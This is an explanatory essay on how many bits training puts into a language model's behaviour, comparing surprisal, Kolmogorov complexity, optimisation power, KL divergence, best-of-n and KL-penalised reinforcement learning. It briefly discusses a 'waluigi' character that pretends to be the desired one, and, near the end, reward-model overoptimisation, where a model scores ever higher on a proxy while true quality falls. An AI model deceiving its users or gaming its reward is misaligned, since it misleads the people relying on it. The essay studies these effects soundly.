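# Measuring how many bits an optimisation process puts into a learned behaviour

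## What it means to put bits into a behaviour

A language model is a program that predicts text. Training it makes some behaviours common that would otherwise be rare. A model that has only learned to imitate the internet may answer a question with a joke or another question, but after further training it gives a polite answer nearly every time. Researchers often express the size of such an effect in bits, the unit of information theory. However, several different quantities are measured in bits, and their values can differ greatly for the same behaviour.

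In the LessWrong post *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Cleo Nardo (2023) argued that training a chatbot's model towards a desirable character makes the opposite character easier to bring out. The post calls the desired character a "luigi" and its opposite, which may pretend to be the luigi, a "waluigi", after the Nintendo characters. One reason given is that once many "bits-of-optimisation" have gone into locating a character, "it only takes a few extra bits to specify their antipode". Nardo put no number on "many" or "a few" and gave no procedure for counting the bits, so anyone who wants to test the claim has to supply one.

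The bits come from training, which proceeds in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that the model gives high probability to the next word in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues any text plausibly, including fiction and common misconceptions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers run the same procedure on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nardo describes the version that OpenAI used for its chatbots, in which people score answers, a second model learns to predict their scores, and training then raises the predicted score. Everything after pretraining is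 called post-training. All these stages are optimisation processes, meaning that they make outcomes that rank higher on some criterion more likely. Nardo also counts writing a clever prompt as optimisation.

### Bits, surprisal and the reference distribution

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured the information in a message by the number of messages the sender could have chosen. If all of them are equally likely, the information is the logarithm of their number, measured in bits when the base is 2. A relay with two stable positions stores one bit, and N relays store N bits because each added relay doubles the number of joint states. Each bit of information halves a set of equally likely possibilities, so it takes five bits to single out one of 32 teletype symbols. Shannon treated meaning as irrelevant to the engineering problem, so a love letter and a string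 of gibberish carry the same number of bits if the sender picks both from the same set of equally likely messages.

When outcomes are not equally likely, an outcome of probability p carries −log₂ p bits, called its surprisal. An event of probability 1/2 carries 1 bit, one of probability 1/8 carries 3, one of probability 1/1,000 carries about 10, and a certain event carries none. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so their surprisals add. Surprisal also corresponds to code length. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) describes a binary code in which the length of each outcome's code word is its surprisal rounded up to a whole number of bits, so common outcomes get shorter words than rare ones.

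Surprisal depends on the probabilities one starts from. If all 26 letters and the space are equally likely, every symbol carries log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. In Shannon's letter statistics for English text, E has a probability of about 0.12 and W of about 0.02, so E carries about 3.1 bits and W about 5.6. For a trained behaviour, the starting probabilities are the reference distribution, meaning the probabilities of the various outcomes without the optimisation whose effect one wants to measure. The number of bits that training put into a behaviour is undefined unless the reference is specified.

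To compare the counts in a toy example, suppose a behaviour consists of 20 yes/no traits, such as whether the model is polite and whether it admits uncertainty. The reference distribution sets each trait by a fair coin flip, so all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible patterns are equally likely. Training targets one of these patterns, and each has a surprisal of 20 bits.

The toy example simplifies a picture in Nardo's post, which represents a character as a list of traits, each with a strength. ChatGPT, for instance, gets +0.8 on "polite" and −0.7 on "racist". Because of this simplification, the 20 bits cover only the trait settings and leave out the work of defining traits such as politeness.

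Treating the traits as fair coins is also a generous assumption. Suppose the base model already shows each trait with probability 0.9. The pattern "all yes" then has a surprisal of only 3 bits, because the base model produces it about one time in eight. A pattern with ten yeses and ten noes would have a surprisal of almost 35 bits. The rest of the example uses fair coins because they make the arithmetic easy to follow, but the trait probabilities in real base models are very different.

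Surprisal belongs to a single outcome. To compare two whole distributions, one can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each outcome x, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the first distribution P and its probability under the second, Q; then average these logarithms, weighting each by P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

For one trait in the toy example, the reference gives "yes" with probability 0.5, and the trained model gives it with probability 0.9. The "yes" outcome contributes 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5), about 0.76, and the "no" outcome contributes 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), about −0.23. The divergence is their sum, 0.53 bits. If training had made "yes" certain, the divergence would be exactly 1 bit. Swapping the two distributions, so that the average is taken under the reference, gives 0.74 bits instead of 0.53.

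The KL divergence is the number of extra bits per answer needed to record the trained model's answers with a code designed for a fair coin instead of one designed for the 90/10 split. The fair-coin code uses 1 bit per answer and the 90/10 code averages 0.47 bits over a long run, so the difference is 0.53 bits per answer.

### Description length

All the quantities so far need a probability distribution. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed a measure that doesn't need one. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of 10,000 ones, which a short program can produce by printing "1" in a loop. The only part of the program that grows with the string is the number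 of repetitions, which takes about 13 bits here. A short program can also generate as many digits of π as needed.

Most strings have no such shortcut, because there are too few short programs. There is one program of length zero, two of length one, four of length two, and so on, for a total of 2ᵐ − 1 programs shorter than m bits. Each prints at most one string, so in the toy example at most 1,023 of the 1,048,576 patterns, fewer than one in a thousand, can have a program shorter than 10 bits. A string of n zeros contains at most about log₂ n bits of information, while a random string of length n almost surely contains about n (Vereshchagin, 2023, *On information content in certain objects*).

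The choice of programming language changes a pattern's complexity by at most an additive constant, which doesn't depend on the pattern. Given the shortest Java program for a pattern, a LISP programmer can put a Java compiler, written in LISP, in front of it and get the same output. So the pattern's complexity in LISP exceeds its complexity in Java by at most the length of the compiler. The same argument works in the other direction.

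But the constant can be large. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, quote Kolmogorov's 1965 guess that reasonable languages would disagree by hundreds of bits, though not by tens of thousands. A few hundred bits hardly matter for the text of *War and Peace*, but they far exceed any complexity we might want to assign to a pattern of 20 traits. Saying that such a pattern has a Kolmogorov complexity of 7 or 19 is meaningless until someone has fixed the language. The same applies to Nardo's "few extra bits", if they measure program length. A large gap between two complexities can survive a change of language.

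No program can compute K(x) for every x. If one could, a short program could use it to search for the first number whose complexity is at least a million bits, and print it. That short program would itself be a description of the number, far less than a million bits long, which is a contradiction. In practice, people compress x with an ordinary compressor such as gzip and use the length of the compressed file as an estimate. This estimate may be far too high when x has regularities that the compressor can't exploit.

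Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y as input. In Vereshchagin's example of the string of n zeros, one program of fixed length prints the string given n, and another counts the zeros given the string, so the string and the number contain essentially the same information. In the toy example, if the target pattern is given, a variant that differs from it in exactly one trait can be specified by naming that trait, which takes log₂ 20, about 4.3 bits, plus the usual constant. Nardo states the claim about opposites as K(waluigi | luigi) being much smaller than K(waluigi).

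### Rare is not the same as complex

The phrase "bits in the behaviour" is now ambiguous, because it can mean surprisal or description length. Suppose training aims at "all yes". Under the fair coins this pattern is as rare as any other, so its surprisal is 20 bits. Its description is two words long, whereas a typical pattern can only be described by listing all 20 settings. Because of the additive constant, this contrast is only suggestive with 20 traits, but it is clear with a million. "All yes" then has a surprisal of a million bits, but a program for it needs only about 30 bits to state the number one million in a form that marks its own end, plus a fixed part for the loop. A typical coin-toss pattern also has a surprisal of a million bits, and its shortest program is about a million bits long. So "all yes" has a million bits if we measure surprisal and at most a few hundred if we measure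 description length.

A message can also carry few bits but need a long description. Grünwald and Vitányi point out in their 2004 paper that a source with only two possible messages yields at most 1 bit per message, however complex the messages are. If a coin flip decides which of two long novels arrives in the post, the arrival carries one bit, but neither novel has a one-bit description. Kolmogorov similarly wrote that the probabilistic measure suits a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but that it is unclear how to apply it to the information in a novel.

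If a computable distribution generates the objects, their expected Kolmogorov complexity is roughly equal to their expected surprisal. This doesn't help much in studying training, because developers don't draw their targets at random. They pick behaviours they can describe, such as "always be honest" or "never insult the user", and the description length of such targets can be far below their surprisal.

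The claim about opposites exists in both versions. Nardo first argues in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, then notes that "semiotic complexity" is probably more relevant to what happens inside a language model, and that the formal connection between the two is still to be worked out. A reply from September 2023, *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, writes semiotic complexity as a surprisal with the language model as its reference distribution: S(X) = −log₂ P(X), where P(X) is the probability that the model gives to the character X.

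According to the reply, the switch also matters because Kolmogorov complexity doesn't account for what a model has learned in pretraining. A program that defines kindness from nothing would be very long, so "kind" has high Kolmogorov complexity. But a language model has already learned from human text what the word means and readily produces kind characters, so the surprisal of "kind" is low. Conditional complexity can account for this learning if the trained model is the free input.

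Semiotic complexity depends on how a model's output is split into a mixture of characters, and a comment under Nardo's post acknowledges that there is more than one way to do this. Without a rule for choosing the split, neither P(X) nor its logarithm has a definite value. The toy example avoids this problem because it stipulates the traits and their probabilities.

The number of bits that training put into a behaviour can refer to any of five quantities. The first is the rarity of the achieved outcome under the reference distribution, which is the idea behind "optimisation power". The second is the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after training. The third is the most information that the labels or rewards could have conveyed, and the fourth is the information that the model actually absorbed from its training data. The fifth is the size of the smallest change to the starting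 model that produces the behaviour.

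## Counting how rare the achieved outcome is

The Waluigi post links to *Measuring Optimization Power*, a 2008 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He proposed measuring an optimisation process by how unlikely a result at least as good would be without optimisation.

The calculation needs a ranking of the possible outcomes, from worst to best, and a reference distribution over them. Take the outcome that the process achieved, add up the reference probabilities of all outcomes that rank at least as high, and take −log₂ of the sum. The result is the optimisation power of the process, in bits:

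OP(x) = −log₂ Σ p(y), summed over every outcome y at least as good as x

Yudkowsky wrote in *Optimization*, an earlier post from the same year, that an optimiser with 20 bits of power can hit a one-in-a-million target.

In the toy example, we rank the 2²⁰ patterns by how many of the 20 traits match the target. Only one pattern has all 20 right, so reaching it takes 20 bits. For a result with 18 right, we count the 190 patterns with two wrong traits, the 20 with one wrong and the perfect one, since all of them match at least as well. These 211 patterns are about one in 5,000 of the total, so getting at least 18 right takes 12.3 bits.

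| Traits right | Patterns at least as good | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 bits |
| 19 | 21 | 15.6 bits |
| 18 | 211 | 12.3 bits |
| 15 | 21,700 | 5.6 bits |
| 10 | 616,666 | 0.8 bits |
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 0 bits |

Every pattern here has the same surprisal. Optimisation power is lower than this for every pattern except the best, because it counts each pattern together with all the others that are at least as good.

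The ranking matters as much as the probabilities. Suppose we rank patterns by the most important trait first, then by the next, as a dictionary orders words by their letters. Two patterns that each have 18 traits right can then get very different scores. If the only faults are in the two least important traits, just three patterns rank higher and the score is 18 bits. If the faults are in the two most important traits, about three quarters of all patterns rank higher and the score is 0.4 bits.

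An observer who picks the ranking after seeing the result can also make anything look optimised. Yudkowsky asks how we know that a random-looking string of 30 coin flips wasn't exactly what some mind wanted. He answers that a claim about preferences is justified only if it shortens the description of later observations or predicts them in advance. Training is an easier case, since developers fix the reward or the example answers before they see the trained model. The reward may still rank behaviours differently from how the developers intended.

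### The same formula in biology

Biologists were already using this formula under the name "functional information", which Jack Szostak introduced in 2003. Hazen and colleagues applied it to text, computer programs and RNA in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007). They write it as I(E) = −log₂ F(E), where F(E) is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform some function at least to degree E. This is optimisation power when every configuration is equally likely and configurations are ranked by how well they perform the function.

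One of their examples is a ten-letter message that gets a fire brigade to a house at the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. "FIREONMAIN" and "MAINSTFIRE" would both work. They guess that about 1,000 of the 26¹⁰ possible strings would bring a quick response, and −log₂(1,000/26¹⁰) is 37 bits (the chapter prints 36). The exact number hardly affects the result, because doubling the number of working messages removes only one bit.

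The count is more reliable in Avida, a simulated world in which the organisms are short computer programs. Hazen and colleagues generated ten million random programs of 300 instructions each and counted how many times each one carried out a certain logical operation. Programs that carried it out more times were generally rarer, and the curve had gaps above 48 and 58 executions in every repetition of the experiment. They suggest that the programs fall into separate families of solutions, each with its own maximum number of executions. A sample of ten million can't measure frequencies below one in ten million, so it can assign at most about 23 bits to any program.

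Carothers, Oestreich and colleagues (2004), in *Informational Complexity and Functional Activity of RNA Structures*, compared eleven RNA structures that bind GTP, a small molecule found in all cells. Binding ten times as tightly took about ten more bits, so RNAs that good are about 1,000 times rarer among random sequences. One of the GTP binders needs about 45 bits, against 35 for an RNA that binds the related molecule ATP, according to *Solution structure of an informationally complex high-affinity RNA aptamer to GTP*. Forty-five bits corresponds to one random sequence in 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion. Laboratory experiments can still find sequences that rare because they can start from as many as 10¹⁶ random ones.

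### Variants of the measure

Yudkowsky's simplest version counts outcomes without weighting them by probability, so the second best of eight outcomes scores −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits. MacDermott and Oldenziel (2023) point out in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* that counting doesn't work when there are infinitely many outcomes. The formula above avoids this problem by using the default probabilities. A score of 2 bits then means that the default chance of doing at least this well was one in four.

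A trained model doesn't produce one fixed outcome, though, so they also average the score over the outcomes that an action a makes likely:

OP(a) = Σ pₐ(x) OP(x)

Suppose the 20 traits are independent. If training leaves each one right with probability 0.9, the average score is 12.9 bits. An untrained model, which gets each trait right with probability 0.5, still averages 1.2 bits, because every outcome except the worst scores above zero. A fair comparison has to subtract this chance score.

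These versions use only the order of the outcomes. Coming second out of three seems a greater achievement when the second prize is almost as good as the first than when it is barely better than the third. To capture this, MacDermott and Oldenziel tried bringing in a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. They replaced the share of probability with a share of expected utility, measured from the worst outcome w:

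OPᵤ(x) = −log₂ [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over y at least as good as x ÷ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over all y ]

The formula doesn't give the intended result even in the paper's own example. The worst outcome adds nothing to either sum, so the second best of three outcomes always scores 0 bits, whatever the utilities.

Their own objection is that the score depends on which outcome is the worst. They say that adding an extremely bad imaginary outcome with probability zero can make the score arbitrarily low, but the formula gives a different result. Take three equally likely outcomes with utilities 0, 1 and 2. The best one scores 0.6 bits, and adding an impossible outcome with utility −1,000 raises this to 1.6 bits, which is its ordinary optimisation power. As the imaginary outcome gets worse, the differences in utility between the real outcomes become negligible by comparison and stop affecting the score.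 The objection about sensitivity still holds, since an impossible outcome shouldn't change the score.

John Wentworth's approach, which the same post reviews, starts from entropy. It turns the utility function into a probability distribution, q(x) = 2^u(x) / Σ 2^u(y), in which better outcomes are more likely. It then asks how many bits it takes on average to record the achieved outcomes with a code designed for q. This average is the cross-entropy:

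−Σ pₐ(x) log₂ q(x) = log₂ Σ 2^u(y) − Eₐ[u]

Here Eₐ[u] is the expected utility under the action. The other term on the right is the same for every action, so gaining one unit of expected utility reduces the number of bits by exactly one. Adding a constant to all utilities changes neither the preferences they describe nor the number of bits. Doubling all utilities also preserves the preferences, but it doubles the difference in bits between any two actions, so the size of a bit here depends on an arbitrary choice of utility scale.

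### An impossibility result

MacDermott and Oldenziel went on to ask whether any formula could do better, and listed six requirements for a measure based on a default distribution, an achieved distribution and a utility function:

- It varies continuously with all of its inputs.
- Multiplying the utilities by a positive number leaves it unchanged.
- Adding a constant to the utilities leaves it unchanged.
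- It is zero if expected utility is the same as under the default.
- A higher achieved expected utility always gives a higher score.
- The score of a probabilistic mixture of two results is the same mixture of their scores.

They proved that the only measures meeting all six requirements are expected utility itself, shifted so that the default scores zero and divided by some unit. The requirement about mixtures forces the measure to be an average of scores of single outcomes, and these averages must rank all distributions exactly as expected utility does. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern then implies that the scores are the utilities themselves, up to the choice of zero and unit. The fourth requirement fixes the zero.

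One measure of this kind divides the gain in expected utility by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. In the toy example, if utility is the number of traits right and the fixed outcomes are the perfect and worst patterns, a model that always gets 18 right scores (18 − 10)/20 = 0.4. This score isn't in bits and doesn't measure how rare the result was.

So the six requirements are consistent with each other, but they conflict with an informal seventh, that the measure should give us information that expected utility doesn't. MacDermott and Oldenziel treat this as only moderately strong evidence against finding such a measure, because a cleverly chosen unit might still make the measure interesting.

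Yudkowsky's measure, in its averaged form, meets the two requirements about rescaling utility and the one about mixtures, but fails the other three. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, an action that always gets the middle one has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that gets the best or the worst on a coin flip has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits.

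Scott Garrabrant's proposal drops the requirement about mixtures. It counts the smallest KL divergence from the default distribution among distributions that achieve at least as much expected utility. For a single trait that goes from 50% to 90%, this is the 0.74 bits we get by averaging under the reference. Oddly, making the trait certain would take infinitely many bits, because the reference still gives the wrong setting half the time and the trained model never does.

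Alex Altair has argued instead that optimisation should be defined by an ordering alone. A comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explains that an agent needs utilities to choose between gambles, but gradient descent only lowers a number and never compares gambles. On this view, a measure of optimisation shouldn't have to meet the requirements about expected utility. That seems reasonable for measuring how rare a behaviour was before training, but it doesn't help measure how much good the training did.

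### Choosing the reference distribution

As with surprisal, the choice of reference can affect the result more than anything else. The outcome with 18 traits right falls from 12.3 bits to 0.6 bits if the base model already gets each trait right with probability 0.9, because it then gets at least 18 right two times out of three.

Some critics think this suggests that the measure describes the observer more than the optimiser. A commenter on MacDermott and Oldenziel's post objects that the better we understand how a machine works, the less its results surprise us, so nothing would count as an optimiser if we had complete knowledge. The reply is that the reference represents, instead of our actual expectations, what we would expect if no optimiser were present, and learning how the machine works needn't change that.

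This answers the objection, but it requires us to know what would have happened without the optimiser. Another commenter gives the example of getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A uniform distribution over all states of the world doesn't reflect this difference. A better distribution would, but to construct it we already need to know which things are easy or hard, which is close to what we wanted to measure. Yudkowsky describes a related effect in *Measuring Optimization Power*. People treat a solution that is obvious to them as likely by default and give it little credit, although a chimpanzee might never find it.

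In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023) accept that the amount of functional information depends on the context, but deny that this makes it subjective, since researchers can specify the context objectively. The same defence applies even more strongly to language models, because the model before training still exists and anyone who has it can run it.

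More than one reference is still defensible. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the reference makes all strings of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 equally likely, each string has a surprisal of about 1,560 bits. Almost any fluent answer would then score hundreds of bits, mostly for being in English, which the model learned in pretraining. Using the base model as the reference removes the bits for English, but the base model's behaviour depends on its prompt. It may rarely give a polite answer to a bare question, yet nearly always give one when the question follows a transcript in which a helpful assistant has answered several others. The number of bits attributed to post-training would therefore be large with the first prompt and small with the second.

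### Effort, value and credit

Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, asked what counts as a random try when someone says that a solution would take a million of them. In the formula, a try is one draw from the reference distribution, so his complaint is about how to choose that distribution.

Commenters under the post raised a different problem, that the score ignores how much work the optimiser did. An exhaustive search, which tries every possibility, would get the maximum score. The reply was that the score applies to a particular system with its own hardware and deadline, so a search that hasn't found anything in time scores close to zero. That is a fair reply, but it means that an algorithm's optimisation power is undefined until the hardware and deadline are specified.

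Another commenter compared subtraction with finding true/false values that make a long logical formula true, a problem for which nobody knows a method that is fast in general. If we set up the two tasks so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at both, a pocket calculator scores as high on the first as a revolutionary algorithm does on the second. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky distinguishes optimisation power from intelligence, which he suggests measuring by dividing optimisation power by the resources used.

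Optimisation power therefore measures how rare a trained behaviour is, not how much training it took. A model that reaches the perfect pattern after 100 examples and one that reaches it after a million both score 20 bits. Nardo's claim is about bits that have "gone into" locating a character, which sounds more like the amount of training than rarity.

Armstrong's other complaint is that the measure doesn't account for how good a solution is. An AI that finds a solution ten thousand bits harder to reach than the human one, but only slightly better, is "not one to fear". A commenter called this a feature, because the small gain reflects how little room the problem leaves for improvement, not a fault in the measure. If half of all possible solutions already score at least 0.99 out of 1, one bit is enough to reach that score, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. The commenter is right,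 but this also means that bits alone don't measure how much a behaviour matters. In the toy example, going from 18 traits to 20 takes 7.7 bits whether the last two concern spelling or helping someone build a bomb.

The measure also gives the optimiser credit for its surroundings. A commenter under *Optimization* said he might build a motor vehicle if he had a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but on a desert island he would manage only a litter, or perhaps a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky replied that this was why he spoke of "optimization processes" and not just of optimisers, since a nuclear power plant requires an economy and a history of science as well as its builders. Under *Measuring Optimization Power*, another reader asked how optimisation power differs from wealth, which also lets people achieve unlikely things. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't equate intelligence with raw bits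 in an arbitrary domain. If a chatbot is polite, then, the bits come jointly from the training algorithm, the people who wrote the examples and anyone who added instructions to the prompt. Working out how much each contributed would take further experiments, such as removing the instructions and measuring again.

Yudkowsky says that highly optimised events are strong evidence for an optimiser. A commenter objected that the size of the tail isn't enough, since we also need to know what an optimiser would have done. If any optimiser in the situation would have achieved at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence that none was there, even though a result that good happens by chance only once in 1,024 tries. Similarly, if training a model to be polite normally has a large effect, a slightly unusual rate of polite answers may be evidence against such training.

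### What can be computed for a neural network

A language model gives a probability for each next token, and the probability of a complete answer is the product of these probabilities. Anyone with access to the base model's probabilities can therefore compute the surprisal of a given answer exactly. Computing optimisation power requires the total probability of all answers at least as good, and there are far too many to add up. Optimisation power can't exceed the surprisal of the given answer, since that answer's probability is included in the total. But this upper bound is usually far too high, because a good answer can be worded in many ways.

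In practice, one can estimate the rarity by having the base model answer the same question many times, scoring the answers, and counting how many are at least as good as the trained model's. If 8 out of 1,000 are, the estimate is about 7 bits. The number of samples needed doubles with every bit, and a 20-bit behaviour turns up about once in a million samples. If 10,000 samples contain no success, a standard statistical bound puts the true rate below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, so the behaviour has at least 11.7 bits, but the sample can't show whether it has 12 or 200. The estimate also depends on the scoring, so if a second model scores the answers, its mistakes affect the count.

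Estimating each trait separately gives the right number of bits only if the traits are independent. A few hundred samples are enough to show that each of the 20 traits appears about half the time, and multiplying those rates gives 20 bits. But the rates would be the same if the base model's characters were either good in all 20 ways or bad in all 20, and then the perfect pattern would have a probability of one half, which is only 1 bit. Only samples that record the traits together can distinguish the two cases. Real character traits surely go together to some extent, since a polite character in a story is also more likely to be patient.

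One could instead count settings of the weights rather than answers, as biologists count RNA sequences. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has at most 112 billion bits of functional information, which it would reach only if a single setting produced the behaviour. Many settings produce the same behaviour, so the real figure is lower, but we can't estimate how much lower by sampling, because a network with random weights practically never writes a sentence. Wong and colleagues describe a similar problem for most complex evolving systems, where even if we find one configuration that works, we generally can't know how many others would work as well or better.

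## Measuring how far training moves the model's outputs

To compute optimisation power, we need to rank answers from worst to best, and we can't estimate optimisation power by sampling when good answers are too rare to appear in the sample. The KL divergence avoids both problems because it compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers, good or bad. We can compute those probabilities if we can run both models.

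Here π₀ is the starting model and π is the trained model. The outcomes are now whole answers to a prompt, and the average is over the trained model's answers, so the divergence is D(π‖π₀). Researchers then average this divergence over a set of prompts. The starting model can be the base model or a later one. Developers who fine-tune on examples before applying reinforcement learning often use the fine-tuned model as π₀, so the count covers only the reinforcement learning. A model that training hasn't changed scores exactly zero, so this measure doesn't need the chance score subtraction that averaged optimisation power did.

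### Estimating it from samples

There are infinitely many possible answers, so the KL divergence can't be computed by summing over all of them. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes the usual estimate, which is the average of log₂ (π/π₀) over a number of answers sampled from the trained model. This estimate is right on average but noisy. Some answers will be less likely under the trained model than under the starting model, so their logarithms are negative, and a small sample can give a negative estimate even though the KL divergence is never negative. John Schulman proposed adding to each term a correction that averages to zero and keeps the term from going negative. Many software libraries use his version, but Amini and colleagues found that its variance can be unbounded.

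Amini and colleagues estimate the divergence token by token. A model's probability for an answer is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities is a sum with one term per token. Their method uses both models' full lists of next-token probabilities to compute the divergence at each position exactly, whereas the simple method uses only the sampled token. It then adds these exact values along each sampled answer and averages over answers. The resulting estimate is right on average, like the simple method's, and never noisier. On a GPT-2 model trained to write positive film reviews, it gave the steadiest estimates of all the methods they compared.

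In the toy example the traits are independent, so their divergences add up just as those of tokens do. If training makes each trait right with probability 0.9, the shift is 20 × 0.53, or about 10.6 bits. If it makes the target pattern certain, the shift is 20 bits, but it would be only 3 bits if the base model had already given that pattern a probability of 1/8. The KL divergence doesn't measure how complex the pattern is or how many bits of reward it took to train the model.

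The last case follows from a general rule. Suppose a filter lets through only the answers in some set, which has probability p under the starting model. Every answer that passes becomes 1/p times as likely, so the divergence from the starting model is −log₂ p. If the set contains all answers at least as good as a given one, this divergence equals that answer's optimisation power. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that no distribution that always gives an answer in the set has a smaller divergence than the filtered one. Reaching a given score on average takes fewer bits than guaranteeing it. Getting each trait right with probability 0.9 gives 18 right traits on average and takes 10.6 bits, whereas always getting at least 18 right takes 12.3.

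### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to the same prompt, a reward function scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This changes the distribution of answers users see without changing the weights, and we can calculate the size of the change.

Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the starting model's answers that score lower. For a single answer, every value of u is equally likely. The best of n answers ranks below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. Its probability density is therefore nuⁿ⁻¹, compared with a density of 1 for a single answer. With natural logarithms, the divergence is

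∫ nuⁿ⁻¹ ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n + (n − 1) ∫ nuⁿ⁻¹ ln u du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

where both integrals run from 0 to 1, and the last step holds because the average of ln u under this density is −1/n. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For n = 16 the formula gives 1.83 nats, or about 2.6 bits. It would take 4 bits to guarantee an answer from the top sixteenth, but the best of 16 falls short of that level more than a third of the time.

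The derivation assumes that u varies continuously, so no two answers tie and the model never writes the same answer twice. Several papers had treated the formula as exact for any model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that for a real model it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However many samples we take, selection can at most make the better output certain, which is a change of 1 bit, but the formula keeps growing with n.

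The error comes from repeated answers, which add nothing to the choice. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats, so it is nearly exact when n²δ is much smaller than 1. In the toy example, δ is about one in a million. If we rank the patterns in dictionary order so that none tie, the error for n = 16 is below 0.0005 nats. For n = 1,000, the bound guarantees only that the error is below about 1.9 nats. The formula should therefore work well for long answers, which a model rarely repeats word for word, and badly for yes/no questions.

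Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of n answers beats a fresh answer from the starting model at most n/(n + 1) of the time. For n = 16, this limit is 94% and the shift is 2.6 bits, so a shift of that size can make a large difference to which answer people prefer.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the weights themselves. If it did nothing but maximise the expected reward, the best possible model would always give the single answer with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward function. To keep the model fluent and varied, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximise

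E[r(y)] − β D(π‖π₀)

where r(y) is the reward of an answer, the average is over the trained model's answers, and D is in nats. The number β sets how much extra reward justifies a shift of one nat.

We can find the optimum without any calculus. Define a new distribution by multiplying each starting probability by the exponentiated reward:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln [π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z. If we substitute this into the quantity to be maximised, the starting probabilities cancel and we get

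β ln Z − β D(π‖π*)

Training cannot change β ln Z, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. So the optimum is π*, the starting model reweighted by exponentiated reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents that take many steps.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. A strict rule, such as never using a swear word, then gives forbidden answers probability zero and keeps the relative proportions of the others, so the KL divergence from the starting model is again −log₂ p.

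In the toy example, suppose the reward is one point for each right trait. Reweighting then multiplies the odds of getting each trait right by exp(1/β). With β at about 0.46, the odds go from 1:1 to 9:1, which gives the model that gets each trait right 90% of the time, with its shift of 10.6 bits. Halving β squares the odds, so each trait is right 98.8% of the time and the shift is 18.1 bits. With any penalty above zero, the perfect pattern never becomes certain. Real training may also stop short of the optimum, because it has a limited number of steps and the network may be unable to represent π* exactly.

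### Reward plotted against KL

The reward used in training is usually a proxy for human judgements, supplied by a reward model. The reward model's mistakes matter more as training pushes harder for a high score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using KL to quantify how hard training had pushed.

Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model. They used its comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score at each KL divergence from the starting model.

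The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers according to the proxy was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. But the gold score on a single question doesn't follow a smooth curve. The best of 30,000 answers was about a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55.

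Averaged over many questions, the gold score R followed two simple curves, where d is the square root of the KL in nats:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b differ between methods and between proxies. For best-of-n, the curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b, so the gain disappears at four times the KL that maximises it. For reinforcement learning, the factor is e², or about 7.4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, about 8.5 bits, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 14.4 bits. This is better evidence for the curve than a fit to all the data would have been.

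Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started with a higher gold score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not measurably change the gold score reached at a given KL. The penalty acted like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

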